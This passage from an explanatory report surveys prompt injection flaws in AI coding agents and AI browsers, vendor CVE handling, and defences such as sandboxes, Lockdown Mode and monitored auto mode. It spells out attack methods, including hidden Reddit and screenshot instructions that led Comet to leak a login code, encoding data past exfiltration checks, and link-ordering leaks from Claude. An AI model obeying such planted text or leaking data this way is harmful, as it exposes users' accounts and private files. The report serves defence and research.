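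The advisory in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) encourages people who have pinned a version to upgrade. An automatic update may not be enough, because the fix changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. Some automated jobs would stop loading their settings, and others might fail without an error message. Google told everyone running such jobs to review them.

The CVE for Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537, followed two months later, on 24 June. Its entry in the public register, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes only the problem with project settings. Readers have to follow the link to Google's advisory to learn about the allow-list and prompt injection.

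Anthropic's CVE for Claude Code is closer to what Guan had asked for. Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. Attackers can have pages there too, so injected text could make the agent send out private files or keys through the site. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory under the date 17 June. In it, Anthropic told people who update manually to install the latest version and said that those on automatic updates already had the fix. MITRE added the flaw to the CVE register on 23 June (*Claude Code*, 2026).

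Red Hat, which sells business software, includes Claude Code in a product called OpenShift Dev Spaces. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the copy it ships as version 2.1.138, which predates Anthropic's fix in 2.1.163. Red Hat marked its own fix as deferred and offered no workaround. Its customers were still exposed, but the CVE let them find out and decide whether to keep using the agent.

Amazon Q received a CVE the same week. The security company Wiz had found that a settings file in a project could make Q start programs with access to the developer's cloud keys. Wiz reported this on 20 April, and Amazon fixed it on 12 May. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), published on 23 June, said that the user had to "trust the workspace when prompted". The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reported instead that the developer only had to download the project. The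 Hacker News reconciles most of the two accounts. Q's users did have to trust the project as a whole, but according to Wiz they got no prompt about the programs Q would start. Amazon's fix added that prompt. Neither Amazon nor the US cyber agency CISA knew of any attacks using the flaw.

This CVE is weak evidence that AWS had changed its mind since Rehberger's report, because the flaw wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Q started the programs because a settings file listed them, and no text had to manipulate the model's output. AWS's bulletin of 3 August, *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), is better evidence. Its full title includes "via Prompt Injection", and it concerns a tool that connects AI assistants to Amazon's message-queue service and could disclose login credentials.

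Vendors still disagree about what counts as a flaw. Novee, which had reported both the Gemini CLI and Claude Code problems, presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August. A single GitHub issue could start one, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*. Anthropic said Claude Code was working "as designed", the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*. A month later the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws that let a project's settings run commands in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Four were still unresolved when 송 (2026) published *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*, which also counted three separate CVEs for Codex.

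## Is prompt injection an unsolved problem, and what do AI browsers show?

Prompt injection is unsolved in the sense that nobody can guarantee a language model will ignore instructions planted in what it reads. But by the summer of 2026, the best-defended products had become much harder to attack, and vendors had found ways to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. AI browsers are a severe test of these defenses because they can read any page on the web while logged in to the user's accounts.

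### How Lyons and The Register frame it

When Lyons shared her story on the Mermaid attack, the subheading shown with it said Microsoft had fixed "this particular" flaw. That implies there are others, and researchers later found more in Copilot. But the subheading is weak evidence of her own view, since editors often write subheadings, and none of her posts from those weeks discusses whether anyone can solve prompt injection.

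She was also a guest on The Kettle, The Register's podcast, for an episode about the 2026 RSA Conference. According to the podcast's summary in Rephonic's *The Register Kettle*, agentic AI is changing both attack and defence, though she might not put it that way.

The Register had been more explicit in April 2023, when the headline on Claburn's article called prompt injection "really tough to fix". Willison, whom Claburn interviewed for the article, wrote that they had gone "pretty deep" into why. "Tough" leaves open whether a fix is possible, which people still dispute.

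Other people did the research and reporting on prompt injection in AI browsers.

### Comet

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can open pages and act on them. In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. The policy doesn't help when the assistant can visit both sites as the user.

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this in *Agentic Browser Security* with a comment on Reddit, so an attacker wouldn't need their own website. Both work for Brave, a rival browser maker that was developing a similar assistant. They put instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it, and then asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already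 logged in, read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August, a further test suggested that the patch worked. Brave published on 20 August, then tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications told the press that the company had fixed the vulnerability with Brave's help, according to PPC Land. Both accounts may be right if Perplexity was referring to the specific attack Brave had demonstrated and Brave to the technique in general.

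Perplexity had good reason to expect prompt injection problems in Comet. Before launching it, the company hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant, and the testers found four injection techniques that could extract private information from Gmail (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026).

Researchers reported more flaws in the autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links. Perplexity later reassessed the report and raised its classification. The security company LayerX put instructions in a link to Comet, much as Varonis did with Copilot. Comet checked for sensitive data leaving the browser, but its checks missed the data when LayerX had the assistant encode it first.

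On 21 October, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet would also follow instructions in an image. They wrote the instructions in faint blue on yellow, which a person can barely see, and Comet read them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Another AI browser, Fellou, partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones even when the user only asked it to go to the page. They also found an injection flaw in Opera Neon. They concluded that the problem was "systemic", because these browsers mix the user's request with untrusted page content and then let the model take powerful actions.

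Brave has a commercial interest in criticising other browsers, but Perplexity's own auditors had found the same weakness. The day after Brave's second disclosure, Perplexity's security team acknowledged in a post that prompt injection remained unsolved.

### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, the same day as Brave's second disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting successful injections within two days. One user hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons, which could put a malicious link on someone else's clipboard for them to paste later. Others succeeded by hiding a few words in a Google Doc.

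Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, responded that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Atlas also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user watching while the agent is on a sensitive site. Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations. Brave had advised browser makers to keep agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing and to ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email.

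Logged-out mode is the more dependable protection because it removes the agent's access to private data, but the agent then can't do much of what people want it for.

Two months later, OpenAI described its longer-term approach in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to build an automated attacker that looks for new injections. In one demonstration, retold in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas against such attacks.

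In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which many news outlets repeated. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* also quotes the more hopeful next sentence, in which OpenAI expected that finding attacks early and responding quickly would "materially reduce real-world risk over time".

Six months on, LayerX found that a page could get AI browsers to leak credentials by presenting the interaction as a game with its own rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, names Atlas and Comet among the affected browsers. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most vendors still hadn't fixed the problem at the end of June. OpenAI's training may well have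 stopped many attacks by then, but it didn't stop this one from working on Atlas.

### The case that there is no complete cure

The security writer Bruce Schneier has long argued that this will keep happening. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, Schneier (2025) calls the weakness a fundamental property of current language models. He writes that there are infinitely many possible injections and "no way to block them as a class".

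He and Barath Raghavan develop the argument in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. A drive-through worker won't hand over the cash drawer just because a customer asks, much as the chef ignores a label telling him to use poison. The worker knows what customers normally ask for and who has authority over the till, and can stop and get the manager if something seems odd. A language model reduces all of this context to similarities between pieces of text. It also tends to answer when it should express doubt.

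The essay calls prompt injection "unsolvable", but the authors write that they don't know whether someone could build an immune model. They are more certain about today's models. They think vendors can block individual techniques but can't provide a general safeguard.

Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have found a mechanism that supports part of this. Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the user and which is the model's own reasoning. The researchers found that models rely more on how the text is written than on these tags, so an attacker can imitate the style of a model's private reasoning and get the model to treat the attacker's text as its own reasoning. Willison reports that the average success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers reworded the attacks to sound less like reasoning. A product might be able to reword incoming text in the same way,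 but a 10% success rate is still far too high for an agent with access to somebody's bank account.

The best evidence against relying on published defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Developers usually test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. These researchers instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, refining them until something worked. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, relays the main result that the attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

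A buyer can therefore learn little from a low attack rate unless the testers were free to study the defence and change their approach. The evidence doesn't prove that every future defence will fail.

### How much better have models become?

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison, who has been sceptical of AI-based defences for years, said this matched his impression that training was making injections much harder. He still wouldn't use such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

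Anthropic reported an even stronger result in August 2026 for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that don't fit the user's request. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the mode with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An Anthropic developer said the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

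The number of scenarios matters more here than the number of attempts, because repeating a failed attack reveals little about a different one. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible injections, blocking all 72 would still be consistent with up to about 4% of possible injections working (at the usual 95% confidence level). Real attackers also look for whatever the testers missed instead of choosing at random.

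Within three weeks, Johann Rehberger had developed an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. He got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run harmless-looking code that loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard Python component. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command.

A reader pointed out to Willison that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since Claude never obeyed an instruction from the website, and Willison agreed. Rehberger's attack is therefore consistent with the score of zero out of 720, but it shows that an agent can resist planted instructions well and still be unsafe to run unsupervised on a stranger's files.

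### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discusses alongside *The Attacker Moves Second*, is a simple version. Under it, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things in one session without human supervision: process untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world.

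The rule is close to the lethal trifecta but also covers damage that involves no leak. It doesn't guarantee safety, since it still allows an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files. A logged-in browser agent breaks the rule by design unless its user approves its actions.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data out. OpenAI says planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Willison welcomed the feature because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, though he took its existence to mean that ChatGPT's normal settings don't protect users against a determined attacker. Stuckey said the mode was for people at higher risk, who would accept losing some functions.

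For coding agents, Willison and Rehberger both recommend a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which ordinary software controls which files and sites the agent can reach. Data can still leak from a sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only sites on an allow-list, but the list included Anthropic's service for developers. The security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

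Ayush Paul found a subtler flaw in the Claude chatbot. Claude could open a web address only if it came from the user, a search or a page Claude had already opened, so an attacker couldn't make it invent an address containing private data. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find its user's profile by opening the links that spelled the user's name. The order in which Claude opened the links gave him the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched. A fix like this is easier to trust than more training, because anyone can check that the software now blocks the request.

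Meta combined several of these measures in Muse, a personal agent it announced in September 2026. Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that the agent uses stand-ins for passwords and payment details, so it never sees the real ones, and that a second agent, Sentinel, monitors its outside connections. Prompt injections still occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before the launch. Meta had also acknowledged in a safety report that Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, was susceptible to such attacks when working as an agent, "like many peer models".

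The stand-ins are probably the strongest part of the design, since an agent can't leak a password it doesn't have. Sentinel is itself an AI system, so an attacker may be able to fool it too.

### Is it like phishing?

OpenAI's comparison with scams and social engineering is useful up to a point. Companies have never eliminated phishing, but they filter email, train staff, and require a second person to approve large payments so that one mistake doesn't ruin them. The Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode are based on the same reasoning.

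Schneier and Raghavan think that models are far more gullible than people, but in Anthropic's research on auto mode, people did worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands. The researchers replaced one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. The low refusal rate probably reflects the tedium of approving requests more than how people respond to a con artist, but tedium is normal when supervising an agent. It is also a reason to doubt any defence that depends on asking the user too often.

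The comparison with phishing is weakest on scale. A phishing email has to fool people one at a time, and they differ in experience and temperament. Millions of people may use the same model, so an injection that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the others. The attacker can also test it privately on their own account. Injections can spread without further effort from the attacker, too. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy published instructions that Copilot for Word would copy from a source document into the one it was helping to write, which could then infect the next.

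Scale also helps the defender, because OpenAI can retrain Atlas once and update every copy, while an employer can't retrain all its staff that way. This makes it unusually important that the vendor responds quickly, and LayerX's June results were not encouraging about its speed.

### Attacks on real users

Researchers demonstrated nearly all the browser attacks described here on their own accounts, so the attacks prove that theft was possible but not that it happened to anyone. In December 2025 Willison wrote that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and wondered whether anyone would take the problem seriously without one. The attack on Cline's users a few months later reached thousands of machines, but the intruder only installed OpenClaw.

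Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This shows that criminals are trying to exploit prompt injection, but it doesn't by itself establish that any agent paid.

In the spring of 2026, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts simply by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thought this barely counted as prompt injection, since the attackers had only made a request that Meta had given the assistant the power to grant.

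A company that lets an agent act on untrusted text will usually suffer no harm, and Rehberger worries that it may then drop its remaining checks because nothing went wrong last time. He calls this "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain how NASA grew used to warning signs before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.
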